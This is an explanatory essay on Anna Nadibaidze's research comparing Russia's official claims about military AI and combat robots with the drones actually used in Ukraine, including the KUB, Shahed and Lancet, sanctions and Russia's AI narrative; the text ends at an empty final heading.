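# Anna Nadibaidze on Russia's War in Ukraine, Drones and Military AI

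## Nadibaidze's work and what Russia promised before the invasion

Anna Nadibaidze is a researcher in international politics who studies how states develop, use and talk about military artificial intelligence (AI). Much of her work concerns Russia. She argues that the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 exposed a gap between the modern, increasingly robotic army that the Russian government had described and the one it sent to fight. A month before the invasion, she had published a survey of the government's promises about this army.

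Nadibaidze is a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for War Studies of the University of Southern Denmark, where she completed her doctorate in 2024, according to the page *Anna Nadibaidze* from Canada's Balsillie School, which lists her as a Balsillie Scholar for September to November 2026. From August 2020 to July 2025 she worked on AutoNorms, a project led by the political scientist Ingvild Bode, and as part of it wrote her dissertation, which used Russia as its case, according to the Center for War Studies' page *Anna Nadibaidze*. The project examined how autonomous and AI technologies in weapons change norms on the use of force, meaning shared legal or social ideas of what is appropriate. Other scholars had mostly looked for such norms in public debate, but the AutoNorms team also studied how militaries design weapons, train operators and fight. The main finding, according to the European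 Union's project summary, CORDIS's *Transforming Norms Research through Practices*, was that these practices had already reduced the human role in specific decisions to use force and made that reduced role seem normal.

In June 2021 she wrote a piece for AutoNorms on Russia's view of human control over autonomous weapons. In January 2022 the Foreign Policy Research Institute, a think tank in Philadelphia, published her survey of Russia's plans and promises, Nadibaidze (2022), *Russian Perceptions of Military AI, Automation, and Autonomy*. That year she also published a journal article on Russia's stance in the UN talks on autonomous weapons and a short piece with Bode on Russian weapons in Ukraine. She made the case about the gap most directly in March 2023, in Nadibaidze (2023), *La guerre « low-tech » de la Russie contre l’Ukraine a discrédité son récit*; the Canadian network RAS-NSA published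 the English version. Also in 2023, she was corresponding author of Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2023), *Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons*, which compares Chinese, Russian and American practice, and she wrote with Nicolò Miotto on how American and Russian officials discuss AI and strategic stability. Her 2024 article examines the Russian leadership's story about AI. Her more recent work deals largely with AI decision-support systems, software that helps commanders analyse information and choose between options.

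### Automation, autonomy and AI

Officials in Russia, as elsewhere, often conflate automation, autonomy and AI, so Nadibaidze starts the 2022 report by distinguishing them. *Automation* means giving a machine a task and a fixed sequence of rules for carrying it out, which makes its behaviour fairly predictable. *Autonomy* means having a machine perform a function that a person would ordinarily perform, without detailed rules for each step, which makes its behaviour harder to predict. *AI*, in the encyclopaedia definition she adopts, is the ability of a computer or robot to do things we commonly associate with intelligent beings. Engineers can use AI techniques such as machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from data, to increase automation or autonomy. But Bode and colleagues point out that a weapon can be autonomous without using AI.

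An *autonomous weapons system* is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Those two tasks are its *critical functions*. Navigation is not a critical function, so a machine that navigates by itself may still need a person to select and attack targets.

The distinction is hardest to apply to *loitering munitions*, drones that can circle over an area and are destroyed when they strike a target. In March 2021 a UN panel suggested that Turkish-made Kargu-2 loitering munitions had hunted down retreating fighters in Libya without direct human control, and media around the world reported the first attack by a "killer robot". The manufacturer's chief executive said that the drone used autonomy mainly for navigation and could not select and attack a target unless an operator pushed the button. Bode and colleagues do not say which account is right,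 because it is very hard for outsiders to establish afterwards which mode a drone was in.

Nadibaidze places weapons on a spectrum, taken from Bode and Hendrik Huelss, that runs from remotely controlled to fully autonomous. Between the two ends are many weapons with some automated or autonomous features, such as air defence systems and guided missiles, which armies have fielded for decades. The spectrum is rough because one machine can sit at several points on it at once. The Marker, a ground robot from Russia's Advanced Research Foundation (Moscow's counterpart to the American defence research agency DARPA), reportedly patrolled the Vostochny cosmodrome in a fully autonomous mode, using cameras and sensors to steer round obstacles. Its autonomy in navigation doesn't settle whether a person or the machine would decide to fire.

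At the start of 2022, Russia's military systems relied more on remote control than its officials suggested. Nadibaidze judged the country relatively better at automated and remotely controlled weapons than at machine learning. Most of its unmanned vehicles were still in development, and human operators controlled the ones in use. Automation also had a long history in Russia. The Red Army developed remotely controlled tanks before and during the Second World War, and automatic air defences during the Cold War.

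The Ministry of Defence's working definition made the terms harder to distinguish. It described an autonomous weapons system as unmanned equipment, other than a munition, that performs military or support tasks under remote control, autonomously, or by a mix of the two. Under this definition, a remotely driven tank with no autonomy would qualify, but a loitering munition apparently would not, because munitions are excluded.

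### The report of January 2022

Nadibaidze worked from open sources: official speeches, press releases, media reports, academic and think-tank studies, and articles in Russian military journals. She presented the result as a first step in her doctoral research, and her main aim was to describe Russian ideas and motives rather than assess the weapons. She later interviewed foreign policy experts and military analysts in Moscow for a conference paper, *AI and Robotics in Russia’s Grand Strategy for the Multipolar World* (2022). For the 2024 article, she compiled an open dataset, *The Russian Leadership's Artificial Intelligence Narrative* (2023), through a keyword search of the websites of the Russian president, the government and three news agencies for the years 2018 to 2023.

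The report is valuable because Nadibaidze recorded the official claims before anyone could select the ones that the war would undermine. It is also milder than her later work. She noted shortages of specialists and a reliance on foreign chips, but concluded that Russia was "already a key player", able to use some of these technologies for its foreign and security policy, and that it did not need cutting-edge AI to be influential. Fourteen months later, she wrote that the modernisation narrative, in which the leadership presented its forces as technologically advanced, had been discredited.

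### Robots by the dozen, drones by the thousand

The boldest target dates from 2014, when the Ministry of Defence adopted a programme for military robotics. It aimed to make 30% of Russia's combat power "robotized, or partially or fully autonomous", in Nadibaidze's rendering, by 2025. The goal was vague, because remotely controlled vehicles might well count as robotic, and combat power could mean vehicles, firepower or something else.

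In March 2018 Sergei Shoigu, then defence minister, said that serial production of combat robots might start that year, according to *Combat robots for Russian troops to go into serial production this year* (2018), a report from the state news agency TASS. In May 2021 he told the audience of an educational lecture series that production had begun. In TASS's English version, carried by the news site bm.ge, he said the robots were "capable of fighting on their own" and would not look out of place in a science-fiction film. Yeni Safak's *Russia launches mass production of combat robots* (2021), from the Turkish press, has almost the same words, so there is little doubt about what he said. In the quoted remarks, he doesn't name a model or say how many robots would be built.

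He was more specific shortly before the Zapad-2021 military exercises that September. According to TASS, he said on the ministry's television channel that industrial production was under way and that there were "already dozens of combat strike robots" with weapons that had a range of up to five kilometres. Even if this was true, dozens of robots were not much progress towards 30% of a very large army's combat power, with four years left.

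Other events in Nadibaidze's chronology of 2021 fit badly with the May announcement. In April the ministry had announced plans for a first robotic unit, equipped with machines such as the Uran-9, an unmanned tank. The Uran-9 had already been used in Syria, where it had notable failures that its developers were still trying to correct. It took part in Zapad-2021, doing reconnaissance and fire support. Then in October the commander of the land forces, Oleg Salyukov, said that his troops would begin trial operation of the Uran-9 in 2022. If the Uran-9 was among the robots Shoigu meant, he had described it as in production and able to fight by itself before the land forces had begun their trials.

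The ministry also failed to keep a smaller promise, made in 2021, to have a special AI department with its own budget by December. Nadibaidze found that the department was still in progress when she finished writing, and her RAS-NSA article dates the announcement of a new AI department to August 2022.

The most concrete number came from President Vladimir Putin, who said in November 2021 that Russia had more than 2,000 drones in service. The figure, as Nadibaidze reports it, does not separate small reconnaissance drones from armed ones, so it is hard to estimate military strength from it. Her two accounts of the statement also differ slightly. In her 2022 report, Putin treats drones as a priority for the integration of AI, and Nadibaidze describes the existing drones as remotely controlled. In her 2023 article, he speaks of drones in service "including with the integration of AI", which is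 a claim about the existing fleet rather than a plan. The earlier account fits better with the rest of her findings.

Larger drones were further off. Russia had reportedly used the Orion, a medium-altitude drone, for strikes in Syria, but its maker, Kronstadt, did not finish building a factory for unmanned vehicles until December 2021. The heavy Okhotnik strike drone was still a prototype, and its developers expected it to enter use in 2024.

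### Why Moscow wanted them

Nadibaidze accepts that Russia is competing for power with the United States and China, but thinks this rivalry explains only part of its interest in military AI. Analysts often explain that interest as a race for power, quoting Putin's 2017 remark that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world".

Some of the motives she found are practical. Russia has enormous land borders and maritime zones to watch, many of them in Arctic conditions, and cameras, sensors and drones could replace some of the people stationed there. The armed forces were short of personnel and wanted to rely less on conscripts. Officials also argued that machines would keep soldiers away from the front line and reduce the mental load on those who remained. Defence spending had fallen since 2015–2016 and was far below American or Chinese levels. Some Russian analysts therefore argued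 that Russia should focus on a few technologies likely to matter in the coming decades instead of trying to catch up everywhere. Azerbaijan's use of remotely controlled drones and loitering munitions in the Nagorno-Karabakh war of 2020 seems to have strengthened their case.

Nadibaidze also links Russia's interest in military AI to status. Putin called AI leadership a question of "the place of Russia in the world", and she reads such language as continuing an older habit of treating space exploration and nuclear weapons as marks of a great power. In her Moscow interviews, military AI and robotics likewise appeared as things Russia must have for others to recognise it as one of the "poles" of a world with several leading powers. Vadim Kozyulin of the PIR Center, a Russian think tank, described combat robots as a symbol of the army's revival, a promising export and a signal that Russia was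 ready to challenge American technological leadership. The Marker robot appeared on a postage stamp in 2021.

Nadibaidze describes a mix of motives without ranking them, but different motives call for different machines. An army that mainly wants to spare its soldiers can do a lot with a simple remotely controlled vehicle, such as the Uran-6, which clears mines. An army that wants recognition needs machines it can show off, preferably ones described as using AI, and can get some of the benefit before they work. The claims of 2021 look more like the second case, but politicians tend to talk about national greatness whatever their reasons for buying a weapon, so a survey of public statements will probably overstate the role of status. Nadibaidze's interviews help, but they were with experts and analysts, not the officials who placed the orders.

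Official statements are still good evidence of what a government wants and how it wishes others to see it, even if they don't reliably show that a weapon works. A target of 30%, for example, is a sign of ambition even if nobody comes near it. Nadibaidze warned that media reports and information from manufacturers made Russian capabilities difficult to assess. In the RAS-NSA article, she adds that officials rarely explain what they mean by "AI", which lets them apply the word to almost any weapon. Russian officials also adjusted the message to the audience. While Shoigu was telling Russians that robots able to fight alone were in production, Russian diplomats were telling the UN that autonomous weapons did not yet exist.

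An official's admission of weakness deserves more trust than a boast, because he has less reason to invent it. That makes Salyukov's remark about trials useful. Shoigu also admitted a weakness, in the same broadcast in which he spoke of dozens of robots. He said that Russian forces had sometimes struggled early in the Syrian campaign because they needed combat drones, but that they now had them.

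## Weapons used in Ukraine: official claims and observed autonomy

A year into the full-scale invasion, Nadibaidze compared the official claims with the weapons Russian forces were using. Her RAS-NSA article describes the war as "low-tech" on the Russian side, where the army made little use of robots and its drones had only limited autonomy or AI. She writes that Ukrainian forces were visibly better at acquiring and using modern technology. Officials in Moscow still maintained their claims, and in December 2022 Putin called for AI at "all levels of decision-making" in the armed forces and said that the most effective weapons worked "quickly and almost in an automatic mode".

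In the first months of the war, The Conversation's *Drones over Ukraine*, which Nadibaidze cites, reported that experts had expected Russia's "killer robots" to be far more potent than Ukraine's drones, yet the robots had hardly appeared. She and Bode questioned such expectations in an April 2022 AutoNorms post, *AI and drones in the Russian invasion of Ukraine: challenging the expectations*. The Conversation's piece also suggests that Russian generals may not have trusted the technology, an explanation her 2023 article leaves aside. The lack of robots at the front is therefore good evidence against the official portrayal of a force already fighting with them, but weaker evidence of what Russian engineers could build, since an army may choose not to use a weapon it has.

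Her article opens with a claim made on 29 January 2023 by Dmitry Rogozin, a former head of the Russian space agency who was then leading a group of military advisers called the Tsar's Wolves. The Marker ground robot was best known for patrolling a cosmodrome, but Rogozin said that four of them would soon undergo a "baptism of fire" in Ukraine. He said the Marker would automatically detect and target American-made Abrams and German-made Leopard tanks once Ukraine received them. Nobody could yet check this, because the trial had not begun and the tanks had not arrived.

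### The KUB, the Shahed and the Lancet

There is much more evidence about three drones that Russia did use in the first year of the war. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023), by two of Nadibaidze's colleagues, gives the fullest account of how these drones work. Nadibaidze helped them with Russian-language sources. The table covers 2022 and early 2023.

| | KUB | Shahed-131 and -136 | Lancet-3 |
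|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what navigates | The drone | The drone, using satellite coordinates | The operator, or the drone on its way to a holding area |
| Who or what finds the target | The operator; possibly the drone, using a stored image | Planners, before launch | The operator, on live video; possibly the drone |
| Who or what chooses it | The operator, as far as anyone has shown | Planners, before launch | The operator, as far as anyone has shown |
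| Who or what carries out the strike | The drone | The drone | The operator, or the drone once it has a target |
| Maker's claim | "Intelligent" and "high precision" | Little reliable information before the war | Can find and hit a target autonomously |
| What observers saw | Unexploded drones in Kyiv; a filmed strike on a howitzer | Wreckage with a simple autopilot; strikes on fixed targets | Filmed strikes on guns, vehicles and radars |

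The first weapon to cause alarm was the KUB, a small loitering munition built by ZALA Aero, a subsidiary of the arms maker Kalashnikov. It has a range of about 40 kilometres and can reportedly hit only stationary targets. In March 2022, photographs of unexploded KUBs in Kyiv circulated online, and several news outlets suggested that Russia might have used a killer robot.

In May 2022, Gregory Allen, an AI policy specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, examined the basis for this in *Russia Probably Has Not Used AI-Enabled Weapons in Ukraine*. He found two press releases. The first described an image-recognition system that ZALA Aero marketed to industry and agriculture, and didn't mention the KUB. According to the second, from the KUB's launch in 2019, target coordinates were either "specified manually" or acquired from an image supplied by the drone's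 sensor. Allen took this to mean that an operator picks a target from the video, and the drone then tracks it and flies into it. Many guided weapons have worked that way for decades, and American policy doesn't count them as autonomous weapons because a person has already selected the target.

Bode and Watts read the same line differently. They think operators may be able to load images of certain kinds of target in advance and let the KUB search for a match, and that it is unclear whether anyone would check the match before the strike. Allen's reading has some support from an executive at Rostec, the state corporation that partly owns Kalashnikov, who called the KUB a domestic analogue of the Israeli Orbiter 1K, whose operators select targets on a video feed. But that comparison is weak evidence, because early press coverage described the Orbiter 1K as finding and destroying targets independently.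 Allen's stronger argument is that Kalashnikov was promoting the KUB to buyers in Russia and abroad and had talked openly about wanting AI weapons, so it was unlikely to keep quiet about an AI that chose targets. Nadibaidze also concludes that Russian sources do not attribute autonomy in the critical functions to the KUB.

There is less to argue about with the Iranian-designed Shaheds. Someone loads satellite coordinates before launch, and the drone flies to them. Nadibaidze found no sign of target-recognition software or sensors. Bode and Watts mention that some Shaheds may carry a camera and the larger model may be able to receive new coordinates in flight, but neither feature would let the drone choose what to hit. They don't class the Shaheds as loitering munitions, because the drones don't loiter. In the terms of Nadibaidze's 2022 report, flying to preset coordinates is automation, even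 when the drone travels hundreds of kilometres with nobody steering it.

Primitive drones can still do a lot of damage. Russia often launched Shaheds in groups of about ten, hoping to overwhelm air defences. On 17 October 2022, a Shahed-136 attack on Kyiv hit an apartment building and killed three people. Nadibaidze uses "low-tech" to describe how a weapon works, and she acknowledges that many of these attacks reached their targets.

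The makers' boldest claims were about the Lancet-3, another ZALA Aero loitering munition, which weighs 12 kilograms and can fly for about 40 minutes. Kalashnikov advertised it as "capable of autonomously finding and hitting a target", and Rostec officials called it "highly autonomous". But the Lancet also sends video to an operator, who can inspect the target before the strike, and Russian forces had flown it by remote control in Syria. They began using it in large numbers in Ukraine in October 2022. Nadibaidze was more cautious about the Lancet than about the KUB, writing that it had carried out some effective attacks, that nobody knew how many Russia could make, and that outsiders could hardly verify whether it had ever attacked in a fully autonomous mode.

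### The Lancet since 2023

Allen had expected Russia to be tempted by the Lancet's advertised autonomy if it worked. A remotely controlled drone needs a radio link to its operator, and he predicted in his CSIS commentary that both armies would jam these links more widely as the war went on. A drone that could finish the attack by itself would be much harder to stop by jamming.

In autumn 2023, videos from Lancet operators' screens began to show a box that moved with the target and the words "target locked", which seemed to indicate automated tracking. By mid-February 2024, new videos no longer showed either. The journalist David Hambling concluded that Russia had introduced the software too early and then withdrawn it, according to Breaking Defense's *The revolution that wasn’t*, and three specialists the outlet consulted thought he was probably right. But a couple of weeks later, the defence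 news site SOFX reported Lancet footage in which the display named types of vehicle instead of showing the general "target lock". It also described an earlier case in which a Lancet had shifted its lock from a vehicle to a pile of debris. If Russia did withdraw the software, the withdrawal was probably short, and the developers were still working on the problem.

Later reports mostly describe a weapon under human control. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts*, a crew of two soldiers operates the drone, and one operator on the ground controls it. Army Technology's *Lancet Loitering Munition System, Russia* describes the export version that Russia unveiled in August 2024, which pairs two kinds of strike drone with a reconnaissance drone and sends the operator steadier video. In January 2026 a Lancet destroyed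 a German-made Gepard anti-aircraft gun in the Kharkiv region after a reconnaissance drone had passed on the coordinates. *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, a US Army War College publication that recounts the strike, also gives Russia's claim of a 77.7% hit rate for the Lancet by mid-2024. Even if accurate, that figure doesn't show who picked the target.

The most useful recent evidence is an analysis of the Lancet's components that Ukrainian military intelligence published in March 2026. According to ArmyInform's *Ukraine’s Military Intelligence Releases Detailed Information on Russian Loitering Munitions* (2026), an operator still guides the drone in real time, while Russian developers are trying to add elements of autonomous targeting with small Nvidia Jetson computers. Defence Matters' *Ukraine intelligence exposes internals of Russian Lancet and Scalpel loitering munitions* notes that such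 a computer could have several uses, including recognising targets, steering the last part of the attack and helping the drone navigate. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* treats the Jetson modules as already in use for autonomous targeting. The Ukrainian account seems safer to rely on, because an intelligence service at war has little reason to play down its enemy's weapons.

Three years after Nadibaidze's article, a person probably still chose the target in most Lancet strikes, perhaps with software that helped recognise or track it. Other Russian drones, such as the V2U, have been more autonomous.

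### What video and wreckage can establish

A video of a drone diving into a parked howitzer would look much the same whether an operator steered it all the way, an operator marked the howitzer on a screen and software did the rest, or the drone found and attacked the howitzer without human approval. Even the Lancet's "target locked" box doesn't settle the question, because software that draws a box around a vehicle may be guiding the drone or only highlighting the vehicle for the operator. Breaking Defense could not confirm Hambling's conclusion without Russian military documents or the drone's code. Alexander Kott, a former chief scientist of the US Army Research Laboratory, told the outlet he doubted that independent confirmation could exist.

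Wreckage is more useful for ruling out autonomous targeting than for confirming it. A drone with no camera or other sensor cannot recognise a tank, so the case against target selection by the early Shaheds is strong. A camera and a powerful processor show that a drone may have been able to recognise targets, but not which mode its crew had chosen. Nadibaidze's conclusion is therefore firmer for the Shahed than for the KUB or the Lancet, where she relies on the absence of good evidence for autonomy. That absence is enough to reject an official claim of autonomy, but it can't prove that no Lancet ever chose its own target.

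The dispute over the Kargu-2 in Libya shows that a confident report may establish little. The UN panel's famous passage is one paragraph in a report of more than 500 pages. It attributes the attacks to unmanned combat aircraft or to "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" (STM is the manufacturer), without specifying which of them attacked whom. The panel added that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator. As Bode and Watts note, that describes what the drones could do. The panel did not state outright that they attacked in that mode or killed anyone.

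The manufacturer's statements are no more reliable. Before the UN report, STM advertised the Kargu-2 as having "both autonomous and manual modes" and using deep learning, a form of machine learning. Afterwards, it denied that the drone could attack without an operator and dropped the word "autonomous" from its description. Bode and Watts think STM probably changed only the wording, not the drone. STM had a commercial reason to boast before the report and a reputation to protect afterwards. Russian manufacturers had the same commercial reason to boast in 2022. If autonomous weapons become more embarrassing, they may also want to protect their reputations, and their denials will then deserve as much suspicion as their advertising.

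### What the operator contributes

Allen concluded that the KUB probably doesn't select its own targets. Bode and Watts ask how meaningful a person's approval is when software has done part of the work. They catalogued 24 loitering munitions from around the world. Most makers say that an operator must approve each strike, and many also say that the operator can call it off. Yet at least eight of the munitions, including the KUB, were described in advertising or elsewhere as having some form of target-recognition software, though Bode and Watts could not verify this. They conclude that many loitering munitions have a latent ability to attack without approval, which an army could decide to use later.

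Soldiers who launch small drones near the front are often tired and in danger, and they may have only seconds to judge a blurred image. Makers tend to picture the operator in a calm, orderly room. Bode and Watts cite research on automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's suggestion too readily, and warn that control may become "more nominal than meaningful". They have in mind cases like the Lancet that locked on to a pile of debris. An operator who has learned to trust the box on the screen might miss a mistake that an attentive one would notice.

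Their evidence comes from open sources, often the makers themselves, and includes no observations of Russian or Ukrainian crews at work. Research on automation bias gives good reason to expect such errors, but nobody outside the armed forces knows how often they occur in Ukraine. A month later, Bode and Watts's *Loitering munitions* (2023) quoted the head of AeroVironment, whose Switchblade drones the United States has sent to Ukraine, as saying that the technology for a fully autonomous Switchblade mission "pretty much exists today". If he is right, the operator's role increasingly depends on what armies allow rather than on what engineers can build.

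### "Precise" and lawful strikes

According to Nadibaidze, the official talk of AI serves both to support Russia's image as a great power, mostly for a domestic audience, and to defend the attacks on Ukraine as lawful. The laws of war require attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants. Russian officials borrowed the argument, made by governments in many countries, that AI will make weapons more precise and warfare therefore more ethical.

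In April 2022 Shoigu said that the launch and targeting systems of the Kalibr and Kinzhal missiles had become more efficient, thanks partly to "the integration of AI elements". That July, Kalibr missiles killed more than 20 civilians in the city of Vinnytsia. Nadibaidze's contrast between the two is damaging, but it doesn't show that the missiles missed or that they contained no AI. A missile can hit its intended target and still kill civilians. Whether a strike is lawful depends largely on what people decide to attack, so better guidance would not have made a civilian building a lawful target. Nadibaidze also argues that algorithms are unlikely to understand a situation in the way the law requires of an attacker.

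Russia has used the POM-3, an anti-personnel mine, in Ukraine. State media called it a "smart" mine with a "nanobrain", and the manufacturer's representatives said it could tell soldiers from civilians on its own. Two experts whom Nadibaidze cites, Toby Walsh and Lauren Kahn, thought this highly unlikely to be technically possible. The representatives also said that the foundation of the "brain" was entirely Russian-made, so enemies could not hack it or understand how it worked. That would make it hard for anyone else to test the claim about civilians. Russia is not a party to the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines. If the mine could do what its makers said, it would select its own victims, as an autonomous weapons system does.

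Vasily Yelistratov, the head of the defence ministry's new AI department, made the broadest claim in August 2022. He said AI was "present in all weapons, especially in high-precision ones", and that more intelligent weapons would mean fewer losses, since "the most valuable thing is human life". He didn't say what he counted as AI. If the term covers any software that helps to guide a weapon, his first statement may be nearly true of modern missiles, but it wouldn't show whether they can recognise a civilian. Nadibaidze contrasts his words about human life with Russian attacks on schools, hospitals and shopping malls. Her evidence is stronger here than in the arguments about drones, because she doesn't need to know what software a missile carries to see that the attacks were neither humane nor confined to military targets.

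### Claims from the Ukrainian side

Nadibaidze is equally cautious about claims from Ukraine and from arms makers everywhere. She quotes the researcher Peter Burt, who writes that our understanding of AI-enabled weapons rests on manufacturers' claims "which are almost certainly exaggerated". In January 2023 the Associated Press reported that Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's minister for digital transformation, had spoken of "a lot of R&D" on fully autonomous killer drones and said that "the potential for this is great in the next six months". Bode and Watts quote a Ukrainian lieutenant colonel, Yaroslav Honchar, who had said three months earlier that his country already conducted "fully robotic operations, without human intervention". The two men may have meant different things by autonomy. A robotic operation could mean that people steer every machine from a distance, or that no person approves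 the attack.

Fedorov spoke only of potential and promised no finished weapon, but progress was still slower than his remark suggested. In February 2024 Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) told Breaking Defense that she was sceptical of reports that Ukraine's Saker Scout drone could find and attack targets alone. Her CNAS study, *Evolution Not Revolution* (2024), found that people still piloted most drones on both sides. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* later reported significant progress in partial autonomy, especially in the air, but called fully autonomous warfare an aspiration and human oversight critical in decisions to attack. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* described both countries as still racing to develop and field such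 drones.

Journalists and commentators, as well as governments and manufacturers, have made exaggerated claims about the war. Kunertova and Herzog (2025) found that Russian threats and propaganda had created myths about advanced weapons such as nuclear-capable hypersonic missiles, while journalists and commentators had made sensational claims about cheap commercial drones. They conclude that those drones changed how the two armies fought but did not have the revolutionary effects that much of the coverage described.

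## Sanctions, industry and Russian capability since 2022

In her March 2023 RAS-NSA article, Nadibaidze wrote that the gap between what Moscow claimed and what its weapons could do would probably widen, because sanctions, a weak economy and the departure of IT specialists were holding back Russian technology. Most of these problems predated the war, and she had described them in her January 2022 report.

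### Weaknesses before the invasion

Russia's most basic weakness was hardware. Nadibaidze found that the country did not make enough electronics to pursue modern forms of AI and relied heavily on foreign parts such as semiconductors. This hardly mattered in peacetime. According to T-invariant's *“Sovereign” Means Military* (2025), a Russian company with enough money could order more than 10,000 Nvidia graphics processors, the chips that do most of the computing when AI models are trained, and have the vendors deliver and install them. It could also rent computing power from Google or Microsoft. Russia never seriously tried to build competing chips, and a modern factory would cost tens of billions of dollars, more than the domestic market could repay.

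Skilled people were also scarce. In a 2019 survey, 69% of Russian businesses complained of a shortage of AI specialists. In a 2021 survey, 68% of large and medium-sized businesses said they had used AI the year before, so there was demand. But more than half of IT students said they wanted to leave the country, even though salaries were rising.

Investment in AI was low. Private investment fell by almost 25% in 2020, and the government planned to spend only 5.26 billion roubles (about $70 million) on AI up to 2024. The Advanced Research Foundation, which developed the Marker robot, had an estimated budget of $63 million for 2021, which had to cover everything from unmanned to hypersonic vehicles. The government itself often named "chronic underfunding, brain drain and import dependence" as obstacles.

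The state also dominated the field. Most AI researchers worked for state-affiliated institutes and design bureaus, and Rostec, which had hundreds of subsidiaries, was the largest developer of military AI. New technology tended to start with a national project or commission rather than a private firm. Nadibaidze thought the leadership had only recently understood how much the armed forces could gain from working with civilian companies.

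From 2005 to 2019, Russia accounted for about 2% of the world's robotics patents but 17% of those in military robotics. Nadibaidze reads the 17% share as a sign of special interest in military uses. The 2% share suggests that the army had only a small civilian robotics industry to borrow from. Neither figure measures how many of the inventions were built. Nadibaidze nevertheless rejected the "outsider" label that Nocetti had used in *The Outsider* (2020), a study of Russia's place in the AI race, and counted Russia among the field's essential actors.

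### Sanctions and claims of undiminished strength

The war threatened to make all of this worse. Export controls cut Russia off from legal supplies of advanced chips, and foreign technology companies and many specialists left the country. With fewer private firms and foreign partners, the state was likely to become even more dominant.

In *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, the economist Kiselev (2026) writes that the war, sanctions and emigration have widened Russia's technological gap with other countries. His best example is Nebius, which the founder of the Russian internet company Yandex set up in the Netherlands. In 2025 Nebius signed a multi-billion-dollar deal to supply Microsoft with AI computing power. Kiselev argues that no company based in Russia could have won that contract, partly because of sanctions and partly because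 no global corporation wants Russian state agencies to see its data.

But he blames the problem more on weak property rights and courts that do not protect innovators than on sanctions. Research spending has barely changed as a share of the economy since 2010. In 2016 Loren Graham of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told a forum in St Petersburg, "You want the milk without the cow," and said that Russia was good at inventing things but bad at selling them.

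Russian officials admitted some of this damage. In December 2022 Maksut Shadayev, the minister for digital development, told parliament that about 100,000 IT specialists, some 10% of the industry's workforce, had left the country. But officials presented the army as well supplied. In October Sergei Chemezov, the head of Rostec, said the corporation could deliver as many KUBs and Lancets as the defence ministry ordered. "We have no funding restrictions," Putin told military leaders in December, adding that the government gave the army everything it asked for. Nadibaidze contrasts Putin's statement with the view of outside experts that Russia's military and economic capabilities had severely deteriorated.

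Chemezov's promise is almost impossible to disprove, because he could blame any shortage on a lack of orders. Putin's is easier to test, and it was partly true for drones. The Institute for the Study of War cites a report that the Kremlin put 243 billion roubles, about $3 billion, into 407 aircraft companies in 2023 and 2024, as part of growing investment in drone developers. That is more than 40 times what the government had planned to spend on AI over a longer period. But money alone could not replace the engineers who had left or make advanced chips legal to import.

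### Why the claims persisted

In her 2024 journal article, Nadibaidze tries to explain why the leadership kept presenting Russia as a future AI leader when its capabilities did not match. She combines two ideas from international relations. Status-seeking is a state's effort to have others recognise its rank, and *ontological security* is the need for a stable sense of who one is, as distinct from physical safety. Russia's leaders see their country as a great power but can never be certain that others agree. On her reading, the AI story helps them hold on to that self-image, and she calls it a "cognitive tool" in a search for identity during uncertain times.

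She selected by hand the documents from her keyword search that concerned political and military leaders, and added interviews, photographs and videos from other outlets. She included pictures of robots because people often depict AI as a humanlike machine. She then analysed the material as a story with a plot, in which the main character is the state, leading Russia towards AI leadership despite obstacles. The story presents Russia as able to compete, modernise and achieve *technological sovereignty*, meaning freedom from dependence on foreign technology.

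Obstacles make Russia's story about catching up hard to refute. Nadibaidze's sources include Putin's remark in March 2022 that the Soviet Union had always lived under sanctions and still succeeded, and his later description of sanctions as an incentive to build a "fully sovereign economy". They also include a 2019 report that Russia's own Security Council had acknowledged a lag in robotics and AI. A story about catching up already allows for such setbacks, which may be why the war could discredit Russia's claims abroad without persuading officials to drop them.

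It is harder to establish that the leaders need the story for their sense of identity, because they would make many of the same speeches to frighten opponents or reassure voters. They also have a plainer motive, which is to make the military more effective. The Defense AI Observatory's *High Hopes Amid Hard Realities* describes a leadership pursuing military AI with growing urgency, in a country that has traditionally regarded advanced technology as critical to military effectiveness. The army's purchases also suggest this practical motive, since a government that cared mostly about its image would have little reason to pay for plywood drones.

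### Russia's place in AI

Russia trails the leading countries in AI, and some Russian institutions admit it. According to the Ukrainian military analyst Sokolov in *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI*, a government-created centre affiliated with Moscow's Higher School of Economics estimated in December 2025 that Russia was three to five years behind the United States and China in generative AI. Sokolov also cites a 2024 Tortoise Media index that ranked Russia 31st of 83 countries. Kiselev describes GigaChat, one of the best-known Russian models, as a niche product made mainly for the state sector.

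Kateryna Bondar, a fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), gives the fullest recent account of Russian military AI in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026). She draws on official documents, more than 150 Russian Telegram channels, and interviews with Ukrainian soldiers. She finds that Russian developers mostly build on foreign models that anyone can download, such as the American Llama and the Chinese Qwen and DeepSeek. Russia's national AI strategy, updated in February 2024, names the United States and China as the leaders and concentrates on putting AI to use rather than presenting Russia as their rival in the most advanced research.

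Nadibaidze predicted a wider gap between Russian claims and Russian capability. Testing that forecast means comparing Russia's capability with its own claims, not with American capability. If the Russian government claims less, the gap she described can shrink even as the gap between Russia and the United States grows.

Moscow has only partly lowered its claims. The strategy aims to raise the country's computing capacity from 0.073 to 1 exaflop (a billion billion calculations per second) by 2030, and to increase the number of AI graduates from 3,048 in 2022 to 15,500 a year. Under a draft strategy for unmanned aviation, Russia would produce about 130,000 aircraft a year by 2030. In February 2026 Putin created a presidential commission to secure "technological leadership" in AI. The plan to make 30% of combat power robotic by 2025 failed, so these targets are better evidence of Russia's ambitions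 than of its future output.

Political control may slow Russian developers further. The Ukraine Crisis Media Center's *Sovereign Intelligence* argues that official pressure forces companies to keep adjusting their models, gradually turning them into propaganda tools. An opinion article in The Moscow Times (2024) had already concluded that Russia would have to give up its hopes of leadership and accept being China's junior partner.

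### The V2U and the problem of proof

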